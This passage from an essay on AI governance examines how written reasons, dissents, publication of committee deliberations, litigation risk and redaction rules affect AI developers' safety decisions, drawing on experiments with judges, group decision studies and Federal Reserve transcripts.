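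Written reasons can also hide a bias that they failed to prevent. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which facts outside the law influenced Chinese judges' rulings, and the judges could use a range of legal techniques to justify the results. Judges may also leave out influences that they need not be ashamed of. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that the Chinese judges they tested spent more time reading earlier cases than statutes and seem to have followed those cases, but rarely mentioned them in their reasons. China forbids judges to cite earlier rulings as the basis for a judgment, and most judges there say that precedent hardly affects them.

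A reader who sees only the finished reasons is unlikely to detect this bias. Liu could measure it because different judges received different versions of the same case. A developer could do the same by giving two groups of advisers the same test results and telling only one group that a competitor is about to launch. If that group approved the release more often, the company would know that the news was affecting how they read the tests.

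### When writing favours the wrong considerations

Liu counted full compensation as the better decision because the law required it, but some people would say that the judges who reduced the payment were being fair. Katz and Zamir ran four preregistered experiments to test whether giving reasons makes judges less willing to depart from a legal rule that seems unjust in the case at hand. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, justifying their decisions in writing made judges keep closer to the formal rules and rely less on their sense of fairness.

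Having to write down reasons would probably make an AI developer's decisions more consistent. An executive who has to explain in writing why the company is waiving a test may decide not to waive it. But a safety framework will miss some dangers, especially new ones, and a rule is easier to cite than an uneasy feeling. When a model passes every required test but experienced testers think something is wrong, as happened with GPT-4o, requiring written reasons could push the decision further towards release.

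Psychologists have found a related problem with explaining preferences. Liu cites 1991 work by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler as evidence that deliberation can leave people less satisfied with the goods they choose. Intuition also sometimes does better than analysis on matters of taste. One explanation is that people rely too heavily on what they can put into words.

Liu thinks this hardly matters for judges, since applying law to facts is mostly analytical. Most of a release decision is analytical too, but judging whether a model's personality has changed for the worse is less so. A developer could reduce the problem by accepting "two experienced testers are uneasy and cannot yet say why" as a valid written reason for another week of testing, so that nobody has to present the unease as a measurement.

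### Whether it matters that the public reads the reasons

Liu also tested the effect of publicity by telling one group of judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions, and telling another group nothing about an audience. The two groups decided almost identically. In a case about an insurer's duty to pay for a man who drowned while saving a child, 16 of 25 judges in the publicity group awarded full compensation, as did 18 of 29 in the other group.

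This is weak evidence that publicity has no effect. The experiment was small, and the judges had little to fear or gain because their names would not appear. Liu's description of the audience is also inconsistent, since one table describes a national news outlet and a famous website.

US government contracts provide stronger evidence. Under a programme for small businesses owned by disadvantaged people, officials could award contracts without competition and without explaining why. From March 2011, they had to publish a justification for any contract worth more than $20 million that they awarded without competition. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) compared large and small contracts before and after the change and found that the requirement made officials much more likely to hold a competition. In a 2021 draft, Stiglitz estimated that it had reduced the chance of an award without competition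 by about 35 percentage points.

That is a large effect on real officials. But they had to publish reasons only if they chose not to hold a competition, so some may have held one to avoid the work or attention. The study also doesn't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of publishing them. It measured whether officials did what Congress wanted, which isn't quite the same as whether they weighed the evidence well.

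A developer could use the same design by requiring a published justification for shortening a test but not for extending one. This would push staff towards caution, even when the extra testing was pointless.

The contracting rule also led officials to make fewer large awards under the programme. Firms near Washington gained and firms with tribal connections lost, perhaps because the Washington firms had better access to lawyers who knew how to write a justification. Stiglitz also found that sophisticated organisations had structured contracts to avoid the $20 million threshold. If only major AI releases needed published reasons, developers could avoid the requirement even more easily by calling a new model a minor update.

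Some of the benefit may come from having any reviewer at all. Stiglitz describes an earlier experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. They gave more if they had to explain the division, especially when they expected someone to review the explanation. A board member or an embedded assessor could review a developer's reasons.

### Information that only one person has

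Groups often decide badly because their members never find out what the others know. Suppose three advisers must choose between releasing a model and waiting. All three know the four reasons to release it, but each knows a different two of the six reasons to wait. All ten reasons count equally.

| | Reasons to release | Reasons to wait |
|---|---|---|
| What each adviser knows | 4 | 2 |
| What the three know between them | 4 | 6 |

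Each adviser knows the same four points for release and two against, so they would vote unanimously to release. If they pooled what they knew, they would count four for and six against, and would wait. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can identify the best choice from their own information alone. A record of dissents would be blank, even though the decision was wrong.

Discussion often fails to bring out information that only some members of a group have. Members tend to bargain over the preferences they arrived with. When they do exchange information, they more often mention what everyone knows, because more people can mention it, and they favour points that support their own choice. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but 18% did when each member had only part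 of it.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups decide. Groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others. After the students had studied this information and named their favourites, the researchers formed groups with different patterns of disagreement.

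When all three students favoured the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When they disagreed but nobody favoured the right candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly. When they disagreed and one of them had favoured the right candidate from the start, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. The success rate did not depend on whether the group had split two to one or three ways.

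The 26% is the most interesting result because it means a dissenter can help even when wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. Members of one group that agreed compared favourites, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning any of the information. In the five-to-two example, the dissenters might be wrong about needing more than three weeks of tests, but the argument could still lead a colleague to mention a problem nobody else had heard about.

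There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but it didn't in their experiment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier experiment did a poor job of creating disagreement. In their own study, the difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and they could not assign students to groups entirely at random because the groups depended on whom the students already preferred.

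The students also had an easier task than a safety committee. They knew that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them had information the others lacked, whereas a committee doesn't know whether a crucial fact is missing. And when a model's risk is uncertain because nobody has run the right test, discussion won't reveal what that test would show.

The benefit in this experiment came from people disagreeing in the same room before they made a decision, and nobody published anything. A dissent written after the vote comes too late to help with that decision, although the prospect of having to answer it might improve the discussion beforehand.

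A developer could ask each adviser to write down a view, and the evidence for it, before the committee meets. The Delphi method is a more formal version, which Collins describes in *Improving deliberation* as a secret ballot plus reasons. Experts can repeat this over several rounds as they move towards agreement. In a review Collins cites, Delphi groups did better in 12 of 14 studies than the combined answers of people working separately. The method relies on written reasons but doesn't need anyone's name, which would suit employees who worry about contradicting their managers.

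### Real and assigned critics

If disagreement helps, a company could appoint someone to disagree. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs assign an employee to write a dissenting report. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews finding that an appointed critic, or devil's advocate, improves group decisions.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than role-played dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who faced a sincere minority with people who faced one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position they had to argue, one known to disagree with it, and one who kept their real view hidden. People who faced the sincere minority came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of the devil's advocates.

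Surprisingly, an appointed critic who actually held the view was less effective than an ordinary dissenter. Perhaps people treat an assigned argument as a performance and feel less need to reconsider their own views. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. The same effect in a safety review might leave the training team more confident after reading the dissenting report, without having learned anything.

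A company can combine real disagreement with a devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) tested whether groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options would keep backing a losing one. Groups did so less when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. This is relevant to long training runs, which a developer may be reluctant to stop after spending a great deal on them.

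OpenAI could therefore look for an employee who already doubts that a run is safe and have that person write the report. If nobody has doubts, an assigned critic is still worth having.

### Experts under pressure

The members of the student groups all wanted to pick the right pilot. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera point out that people in real groups often also compete with one another, which the classic experiments left out. At an AI developer, the manager of a training team may know about a flaw in the tests and know that mentioning it will delay her project. Disagreement won't necessarily bring out a fact that someone has a reason to hide. Direct questions from the committee are more likely to, especially if the company records the answers.

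The Chinese judges were professionals, but they decided imaginary cases in a classroom, with no money at stake and no competitor about to launch. The evidence from central banks covers real expert committees, though much of it is about how members behave when they expect the public to read their words. The experiments are at best suggestive for a safety committee facing a commercial deadline and an uncertain technical question.

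Deadlines are less of an obstacle than they seem. The groups that disagreed needed about 11 more minutes, and judges who wrote their reasons first spent about two minutes longer on the robbery case. Even a hundred times as much extra work would add less than three days to a release decision.

A developer could test these methods on its own staff. Most safety decisions are small, such as whether to adjust a filter or accept a slightly shorter evaluation. For a year, the company could choose half of them at random and have advisers write down their reasons and forecasts separately before discussing them, and handle the other half as usual. Reviewers who didn't know which method was used could then check how much of the available evidence went into each decision. The company should include some decisions tied to a launch date, because careful thought is most likely to be cut short there.

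## How people behave when they know they will be read

Advisers in an internal trial would know that only colleagues would read what they wrote. Publication adds readers who might later hire, praise or blame them. An adviser with doubts about a model then has to think about how her objection will look, as well as whether it is right.

### When a doubt is worth writing down

An example with invented numbers illustrates her choice. Suppose 20% of models at this stage are unsafe, and her private reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 models, she sees a warning sign in 14 of the 20 unsafe ones and 24 of the 80 safe ones. So when she sees a warning sign, the chance that the model is unsafe is 14 in 38, or about 37%.

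If she dissents, she will be proved right if the model turns out to be unsafe, and will have raised a false alarm if it turns out to be safe. A false alarm is 24/14, or about 1.7, times as likely as being proved right, so she gains by dissenting only if the benefit to her of being proved right is more than about 1.7 times the damage to her from a false alarm. This leaves out her wish to prevent the harm an unsafe model could do, which would make her more willing to dissent.

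The value she places on vindication, relative to the harm a false alarm does her, can also be too high. In the 62 cases where she sees no warning sign, six models are unsafe and 56 are safe. If the ratio is above about 9.3, she gains on average by dissenting even in these cases. Readers then learn nothing from her dissents, because she dissents every time.

Publication can raise or lower the ratio of the credit an employee gets for a correct warning to the embarrassment she suffers for a false alarm. Suppose that inside the company the credit is 2 and the embarrassment is 1, which is just enough for her to dissent. If publishing her name doubles the credit and triples the embarrassment, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and she keeps quiet. If it triples the credit and doubles the embarrassment, the ratio rises to 3 and she speaks up more confidently.

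A dissenter is also vindicated only if somebody finds out that she was right. If half of all unsafe models never cause visible trouble, and people count those as false alarms, she needs a ratio of about 4.4. If she persuades the committee to hold a model back, she may never get credit, because nobody sees the accident she prevented.

Her colleagues' opinions are evidence too. If an equally reliable colleague has looked at separate evidence and seen nothing wrong, his reassurance cancels out her warning sign. The chance that the model is unsafe goes back to 20%, and she would need vindication to help her four times as much as a false alarm would hurt her. If he also saw a warning sign, the chance rises to 58%, and she would dissent even if vindication helped her a little less than a false alarm would hurt her. Some of what looks like timidity in a committee is therefore reasonable.

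American federal judges have less to fear from a false alarm, but even they hold back some dissents, as Brandeis did. Whether or not she is right, a dissenting judge has to write an opinion that isn't needed to decide the case, then work for years with the colleagues she has criticised. If vindication is worth +2 to the adviser and a false alarm −1, the expected gain from dissenting is only about 0.1, so a weekend of extra writing could easily outweigh it. A developer could reduce that work by accepting half-page dissents and giving advisers working time to write them.

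### Experts who want to look competent

Economists have built models of experts who care about their reputations. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) found that an employer benefits from seeing the consequences of an expert's choice, but that seeing the choice itself can do harm.

In one of his examples, adapted here to safety testing, half of all testers are skilled and half of all models are unsafe. A skilled tester always recognises an unsafe model but can only guess about a safe one, and an unskilled tester guesses every time. If the employer learns only whether a tester was right, testers do best by following their evidence, and they are right five times in eight.

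Now suppose the employer also sees each verdict. If the model is unsafe, a tester who warned has a two-in-three chance of being skilled, and one who cleared it is certainly unskilled. If the model is safe, the employer learns nothing about skill from either verdict. A warning never looks worse than a clearance and sometimes looks better, so every tester has a reason to warn. If they all do, they are right only half the time, and the employer can no longer tell who is skilled.

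Conformity in this sense means doing what a skilled person would probably do, which need not mean agreeing with the boss. If readers thought the best testers were those who could recognise a safe model, testers would feel pressure to clear every model. Advisers at an AI developer may feel pressure both to warn, because outside researchers might admire them for it, and to approve, because managers might admire the person who got the product out.

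A tester who ignores her evidence is more likely to be wrong, so fear of failure limits this behaviour. Prat concluded that an employer can safely reveal more about choices when their consequences are easier to observe, and that a choice should generally stay secret until its consequences are known. He noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, does not release working papers until the government has carried out the decision they relate to.

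An employer's promise not to look back at an expert's advice is hard to keep, because the employer gains most from looking in the same cases where the promise would have made the expert more honest. After a serious accident with an AI model, almost everyone would want to read what the advisers wrote, whatever the company had promised them.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) models a group deciding whether to start a risky project. In the model, competent members always read the situation correctly, so if two members disagree, at least one is not competent. Once the group has decided, everyone therefore has a reason to support the decision in public, including those who argued against it.

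The same concern can also distort the decision. If a project needs every committee member's support, going ahead shows they agreed, while rejecting it may mean they were split. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested a version in which two-thirds of members were competent. An outsider who expects the committee to act on its evidence should put the chance that a member is competent at 77% if the project goes ahead and 61% if it does not. Members with conflicting evidence would therefore look more competent if they went ahead.

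OpenAI's guidelines for training runs create a similar situation by letting any of three senior reviewers veto a run. If none of them does, outsiders can assume all three agreed. A reviewer who wants the group to look competent therefore has some reason to approve.

People who know they will be judged might decide or say whatever makes them look good, but an experiment by Renes and Visser gives only mixed support for this worry. Its 282 participants acted as committee members or evaluators. The evaluators thought better of committees that approved projects, but members whose pay depended on those ratings did not approve doubtful projects any more often than members whose pay did not. The evaluators also learned considerably more about members' ability when members stated how confident they were in the decision. In theory, members would always have said whatever looked best, making those statements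 worthless, but many of them were fairly honest.

Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, found a different bias under secret voting, where outsiders judge each member by the group's decision. If a reform needs more than a simple majority, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Open votes remove this effect, although secret votes with the right voting rule may still produce better decisions.

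If a developer required five of seven votes for a release, secret voting might make its committee more cautious, according to Levy's model, or more willing to release, according to Visser and Swank's. The models make different assumptions about what members know about their own ability and whether they can talk to one another. Neither can reliably predict whether publication would lead to more releases or fewer.

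### A test of open votes and open debate

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) compared three levels of openness in a laboratory experiment with 132 students in Zurich. Pairs had to decide whether a hidden jar was blue or red. One member in four knew the color, and the rest had a clue that was right 55% of the time. The pair's decision was blue unless both members voted for red. An observer then estimated how likely each member was to have known the color, and members earned more when the estimate was higher.

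| What the observer saw | All wrong decisions | Wrong when the status quo was right | Wrong when change was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision only | 27.0% | 28.3% | 25.8% |
| The decision and each vote | 30.8% | 15.5% | 46.1% |
| The decision, votes and discussion | 33.3% | 15.8% | 50.7% |

When the observer saw only the decision, poorly informed members always gave way to a partner who had the opposite clue and claimed to be well informed. When the observer could see everything, they gave way less than half the time, because changing their minds would have revealed that they knew little. About half of the members who claimed to be well informed in these open discussions were lying, compared with fewer than 1% when the observer saw only the decision.

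Publishing the votes while keeping the discussion secret was almost as harmful as publishing everything. Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to work as well as full secrecy, but some well-informed members misled their partners about what they had seen, apparently to stand out as the one who voted correctly. They lied about 19% of the time. A developer that protects its discussions but publishes how each adviser voted could have the same problem.

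The effect of openness on safety would depend on the developer's default. If the developer waits unless every adviser agrees to release, then judging by the figures, openness would cut mistaken releases by almost half and roughly double needless delays. A cautious person might accept that trade. If the developer releases unless every adviser agrees to stop, openness would have the opposite effect, increasing the number of dangerous mistakes.

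The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Its members gained from a correct decision only through their reputations, whereas safety advisers presumably care whether a model hurts people. The members were also strangers with no record of previous decisions. An adviser whose colleagues have known her for years has less need to bluff and is less likely to fool them.

### What happened at the US central bank

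The best field evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to release the old transcripts, and later committed to publishing future ones with a five-year delay.

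The case shows that people may be wrong to count on confidentiality, since members who had spoken freely for years found that the public would read their words. It is also a useful natural experiment because the members neither chose the change nor expected it.

Greenspan warned Congress that if members of the Federal Open Market Committee had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage tested whether members became more reluctant to disagree. They found in a 2004 working paper that members did, over both the interest rate and the committee's "bias", its signal about the likely direction of future rate changes.

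*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) counted dissents in the four years before and after 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Voting members' dissents in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Governors' dissents in discussion | 17 | 5 |

Dissents in discussion fell by 71% among the governors but by only 29% among the regional presidents. Swank and colleagues thought that much of the argument had moved to private meetings beforehand. The governors work in the same buildings, while the presidents are spread around the country. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described a board meeting held without the presidents on the day before the committee met as "a much truer give-and-take" than the formal meeting.

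If that is right, the governors kept disagreeing, but publication made the transcripts a worse record of their disagreements. If a developer published full records of its safety committee's meetings, the members might argue in private beforehand and then agree politely in the meeting itself.

The fall could have had causes besides the change in disclosure. Monetary policy might have become easier to set, though Swank and colleagues found that after 1993 more meetings than before departed from what the committee had signalled. The committee's membership also changed. Members had smoothed over disagreements even when they thought that nobody would read the debate. Meade (2005) found that between 1989 and 1997 voting members voiced disagreement with the proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but cast dissenting votes only 7.5% of the time. The chair's power is another reason for unity. According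 to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), policy has historically followed the chair's preference far more closely than any other member's.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing newcomers with experienced members. Both groups faced the same economy, but newcomers had more need to build a reputation, so publication should have affected them more. The study covered 149 meetings under Greenspan and measured what each person talked about, using a program that sorts words into topics.

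Overall, the meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members used more numbers. In the first of a meeting's two main parts, when members report on the economy after weeks of preparation, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared harder. In the second, when members respond to the chair's proposal, newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

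Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This fits the model in *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012), in which members who expect the public to read their deliberations work harder and so make correct decisions more often.

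This influence over the topics is encouraging for supporters of publication, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates. A newcomer might bring many useful figures to the meeting and still not tell the chairman that he had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. On a safety committee, that silence could matter more than the useful figures.

The difference between the two parts of the meeting suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit by publishing the assessments advisers write before they meet and keeping their discussion private. Advisers would have a reason to prepare, and they could still test half-formed ideas on one another or admit that a colleague had changed their minds.

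### Written warnings and lawsuits

An adviser who writes down a warning also creates evidence against her employer. In an American lawsuit, an injured person can usually obtain the company's relevant documents before trial, including unpublished ones. A negligence claim often depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take a reasonable precaution. If the model in the five-to-two example hurt someone, a memo warning that three weeks of testing was too short would help the victim prove both.

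Company lawyers may therefore encourage staff to raise doubts by telephone or in person. This protects the company less than it seems to, because witnesses can still testify about a conversation. It also deprives the company of its best defence, a written record of its answer to those doubts. If the majority replied that the results had stopped changing on day twelve, but nobody wrote that down, the company would have to rely on what people remember years later.

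*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation can reduce a responsible developer's liability. The paper points out that American courts judge a company by what was reasonable, not just by what its industry normally did. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver because a radio cost little compared with the cargo, even though most tugs at the time had none. An AI developer therefore cannot count on the defence that its rivals tested no longer than it did.

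Kierans and colleagues also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its legal exposure and help it get insurance. That research covered governance records in general, so it is weaker evidence about memos from colleagues who thought the company was making a mistake. Such a memo helps the company's defence largely when it has a careful reply showing that the company considered the danger, because an unanswered memo shows that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

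The tugboat case also suggests that a company should take specific dissents most seriously. A court can do little with a general complaint that AI is dangerous. If the two dissenters had asked for a fresh team to test the model for one more week, a court could compare the cost of that week with the harm. The most useful dissents are therefore also the most damaging to ignore, which gives a company good reason to act on them but also tempts it to discourage people from writing them.

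US government agencies have a protection that companies lack, the deliberative-process privilege, which often lets them withhold advice and drafts from before a decision. It generally does not cover purely factual material or the reasons for the final decision. The Supreme Court gave the usual argument for such secrecy in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Watergate case, when it said that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances" (quoted in Prat). The Court recognised a privilege for presidential conversations but still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial.

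A company can usually keep its requests for legal advice confidential, but copying a lawyer into a safety memo does not make the test results secret. The company therefore can't promise its advisers that no court will ever read their objections. Because the memo might come out anyway, publishing it adds less legal risk than it seems to. The main effect of publication is that potential claimants would know about the memo's warning before deciding whether to sue.

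### When the document holds up the launch

If a developer must publish its reasons and dissents on the day it releases a model, everyone working on the launch will want the document finished. Suppose the committee votes on Friday and the company plans to release on Monday. The dissenters have to set out their case, and the majority has to answer it, in one weekend. They will probably write something short and vague, and researchers who could have been testing the safeguards will spend the weekend editing.

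A launch deadline puts pressure on dissenters. As it nears, their unfinished memo may be the only thing delaying a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. They could reasonably decide that a full account of their doubts is not worth their colleagues' resentment.

Tying publication to launches also directs attention to the wrong stage. Much of the danger may arise while a model is used only inside the company, and a developer might use one this way for months before releasing it, or never release it. A regular schedule, like the one for Anthropic's risk reports, would cover these models too, but it gives writers more time to rationalise.

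A developer could avoid both the rush and the rationalising by separating the writing from the publishing. Advisers would file brief, dated notes before the vote, and the company would publish a fuller account within, say, a month. Readers could then check the account against notes that nobody had time to polish. If the notes revealed a serious unanswered objection, the company should delay the release as well as the account.

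### Threats and appointments

People gain bargaining power when their dissent will be made public. Alan Blinder, a former Federal Reserve vice-chairman quoted by Swank and colleagues, observed that even a dominant chairman must sometimes shift position to keep the support of wavering members, so that the committee appears united. Such bargaining can improve a decision. In the five-to-two example, the dissenters might agree to support the release in return for another week of testing.

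If dissents are published, an adviser could threaten to write one unless her team received more staff or her own project got priority. The company might agree in order to avoid an embarrassing headline, and readers would see a unanimous decision. To discourage this, the committee could require every objection to name the evidence behind it and what would resolve it. It could also record which objections were withdrawn and what had changed. If an adviser dropped her doubts about the tests in exchange for three new employees, an auditor would see from the record that nobody had answered those doubts.

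Executives can respond to public dissent by choosing advisers who are unlikely to dissent. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so it can replace a troublesome member within a year without dismissing anyone. A run of unanimous votes might then mean either safer models or more agreeable advisers.

Voting at the Federal Reserve offers some evidence that the way officials are appointed affects how often they dissent. The regional presidents are chosen by their own banks' boards, with the governors' approval, so they depend on Washington less than a chief executive's appointees depend on him. Calomiris (2020) reports that the presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents on the Fed's interest-rate committee between 1994 and 2013. The governors cast only four, after dissenting about 200 times between 1957 and 1993. Independence explains only part of the gap between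 presidents and governors. The presidents also wanted higher interest rates more often, and they did not take part in the governors' private discussions.

Even the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks felt some pressure. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career to build and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". An AI developer could reduce that pressure on its advisers by letting its board appoint some of them for longer terms. Those advisers would still need access to the evidence and to the informal conversations where colleagues make decisions. Otherwise they would be independent but poorly informed.

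### Comparing the remedies

Delaying publication seems the simplest remedy, and Prat's argument supports it, though the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that even a five-year delay does not remove the pressure of being read, since members changed their behaviour at once. Five years would be far too long for AI developers, who replace their models within months. A delay of six months to a year would let readers see how a model had behaved in use while the lesson could still affect later decisions.

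A company could instead publish dissents only after a serious incident. An adviser would then gain more from being proved right and risk little more from a false alarm, so she would be more willing to speak. But if nobody ever saw the false alarms, a nervous adviser could file a dissent against every release to protect herself, and her dissents might stop being informative. Readers would also see only the dissenters who had been right. Publishing every dissent after a fixed delay would avoid both problems.

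Outside the company, anonymity makes a false alarm less damaging to the dissenter, but it also takes away public credit for being right. It should help people who fear hostile strangers or future employers more than it helps those who fear their managers, because everyone on a committee of seven will know who the two dissenters are. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and whatever the reasons, some employees may now worry more about the company than about the public.

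The evidence gives more support to unsigned summaries. A summary could report that two advisers thought the testing was too short, give their argument and the majority's reply, and leave out who said what. The Zurich experiment is a reason to leave out individual votes as well. The main danger is that the company will write the summary and replace a specific objection to the length of the tests with "some members noted uncertainties." The dissenters should therefore approve the description of their view, and if they and the company cannot agree on the wording, the company should publish the dissenters' version.

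In 2014, according to Hansen and colleagues, the Federal Reserve published minutes and transcripts, the Bank of England published only minutes, and the European Central Bank published neither. Both European banks have since become more open. An AI developer could likewise start with summaries, and check whether its advisers' arguments had become blander before publishing more detail.

Rules against retaliation can ease advisers' fear of losing their jobs over a dissent. A privilege against using dissents in court would ease the company's fear of lawsuits and give its lawyers less reason to prefer phone calls to written records. Hospitals in the United States already have a similar privilege, because federal law generally keeps the safety analyses they prepare for patient-safety organisations out of lawsuits, though not the patients' own medical records.

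A similar privilege for AI developers would have a serious drawback, because people injured by a model might lose the best proof that the company had ignored a warning. Lawmakers could limit the damage by protecting only the advisers' opinions, not the test results. The protection would apply only if the company had answered the objection in writing before the release and given both the objection and the reply to a regulator.

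## Dangerous and confidential information

Legal protection might make companies less nervous about written dissents, but it would not make every dissent safe to publish. An adviser who thinks a safeguard is weak may have to describe the weakness to make her case, and an attacker could use the same description. Companies also keep secrets for business reasons, and readers can't tell whether a redacted paragraph would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

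### Grounds for secrecy

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and so can a general idea without any details, if it leads someone to try something dangerous. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous, because an attacker can learn from it which of many possibilities are worth pursuing.

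Bostrom was cataloguing the many ways true information can do harm, so he included the loss of intellectual property and even embarrassment. A company that used his definition to decide what to redact could justify hiding almost anything. For safety decisions, it makes more sense to reserve the term "information hazard" for information that could help someone hurt people outside the company, and to handle other secrets differently.

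Trade secrets include how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Publishing them mainly hurts the company, but it can safely show them to a regulator or outside reviewer who has promised confidentiality. Publishing security details, such as which attacks a filter tends to miss, can hurt the public, but often only until the company fixes the problem. People who find flaws in ordinary software commonly tell the maker in private and publish after the repair or after a set period, often 90 days. A developer could handle a filter's weaknesses the same way, but not instructions for making a weapon, which may stay dangerous for decades.

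A company can usually protect someone's privacy by removing only names and other identifying details. Embarrassment is not a good reason for secrecy. For example, if managers refused a request for more testers, publishing this would not help an attacker or a rival, and outsiders would want to know it when judging the tests.

Some passages fall under several of these headings. An account of how a company trained its model to refuse dangerous requests may be a trade secret and may also help attackers undo the training. The company should then give both reasons for withholding it, because they apply for different lengths of time.

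### Why reasons reveal more than conclusions

A developer that restricts a model to vetted customers reveals that it is worried about something, and to justify the restriction it may have to name the misuse it fears most, which draws attention to that misuse. To justify a general release, it may have to name the safeguards it relies on, and a careful reader can work out which of them would have to fail for someone to misuse the model. An honest account of the evidence also includes the limits of the tests, and a list of methods the testers never tried would give an attacker somewhere to start.

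Dissents are likely to reveal the most. The majority can simply write that the tests found nothing, but a dissenter who thinks the protection isn't good enough has to name the gap to convince anyone else. The specific objections that a company should take most seriously are therefore also the riskiest to publish while the gap remains.

This gives companies a legitimate reason to withhold more from dissents than from majority opinions. Readers would then see a stronger case for each release than the advisers saw. A developer could reduce that bias by always disclosing that someone objected and what the objection was generally about, then adding the details once it has fixed the problem.

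### How courts publish secret rulings

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for national security. It usually hears only from the government, and for decades it published almost nothing. Under the USA Freedom Act of 2015, the government must review each opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and release as much of it as practicable, with redactions if necessary. If releasing even a redacted opinion would endanger national security, the government must publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation.

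When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the Act also normally requires the court to appoint an outsider who has access to classified information and can argue for privacy and civil liberties. Without this person, the judges might hear only the government's argument.

Redacted court rulings can still include findings against the government. In October 2019 the US government released a 2018 ruling in which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted communications violated federal law and the Fourth Amendment. But the executive branch decides what to redact from rulings about its own conduct, much as an AI developer redacts its own risk report.

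In some British national security cases, a judge hears sensitive evidence without one of the parties present, then writes a closed judgment as well as an open one. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that party without permission, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation.

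The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), in which an Iranian bank challenged sanctions. The government had asked the justices to read a closed judgment from a lower court, and they found nothing in it that could have affected their reasoning. Lord Neuberger wrote that a judge who relies on secret material should identify every conclusion in the open judgment that depends on it, and disclose as much about the material as possible.

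A developer could easily adopt Lord Neuberger's rule, which would let readers separate the conclusions they can check from those they have to take on trust. The case also shows why someone other than the party claiming secrecy should read the secret material, since the justices had to read it to learn that it was irrelevant.

### What developers must disclose about redactions

Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a public risk report. The list does not include avoiding embarrassment, but it is not exhaustive. Since July 2026, the company's policy has required it to disclose the existence of each redaction. The company also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level".

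California's SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions long after an accident.

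The California rule is stricter than Anthropic's because it lets developers withhold information only on the grounds it lists and requires them to justify doing so, whereas Anthropic only aims to give a justification. However, the California rule covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it might not apply to a voluntary account of a safety decision.

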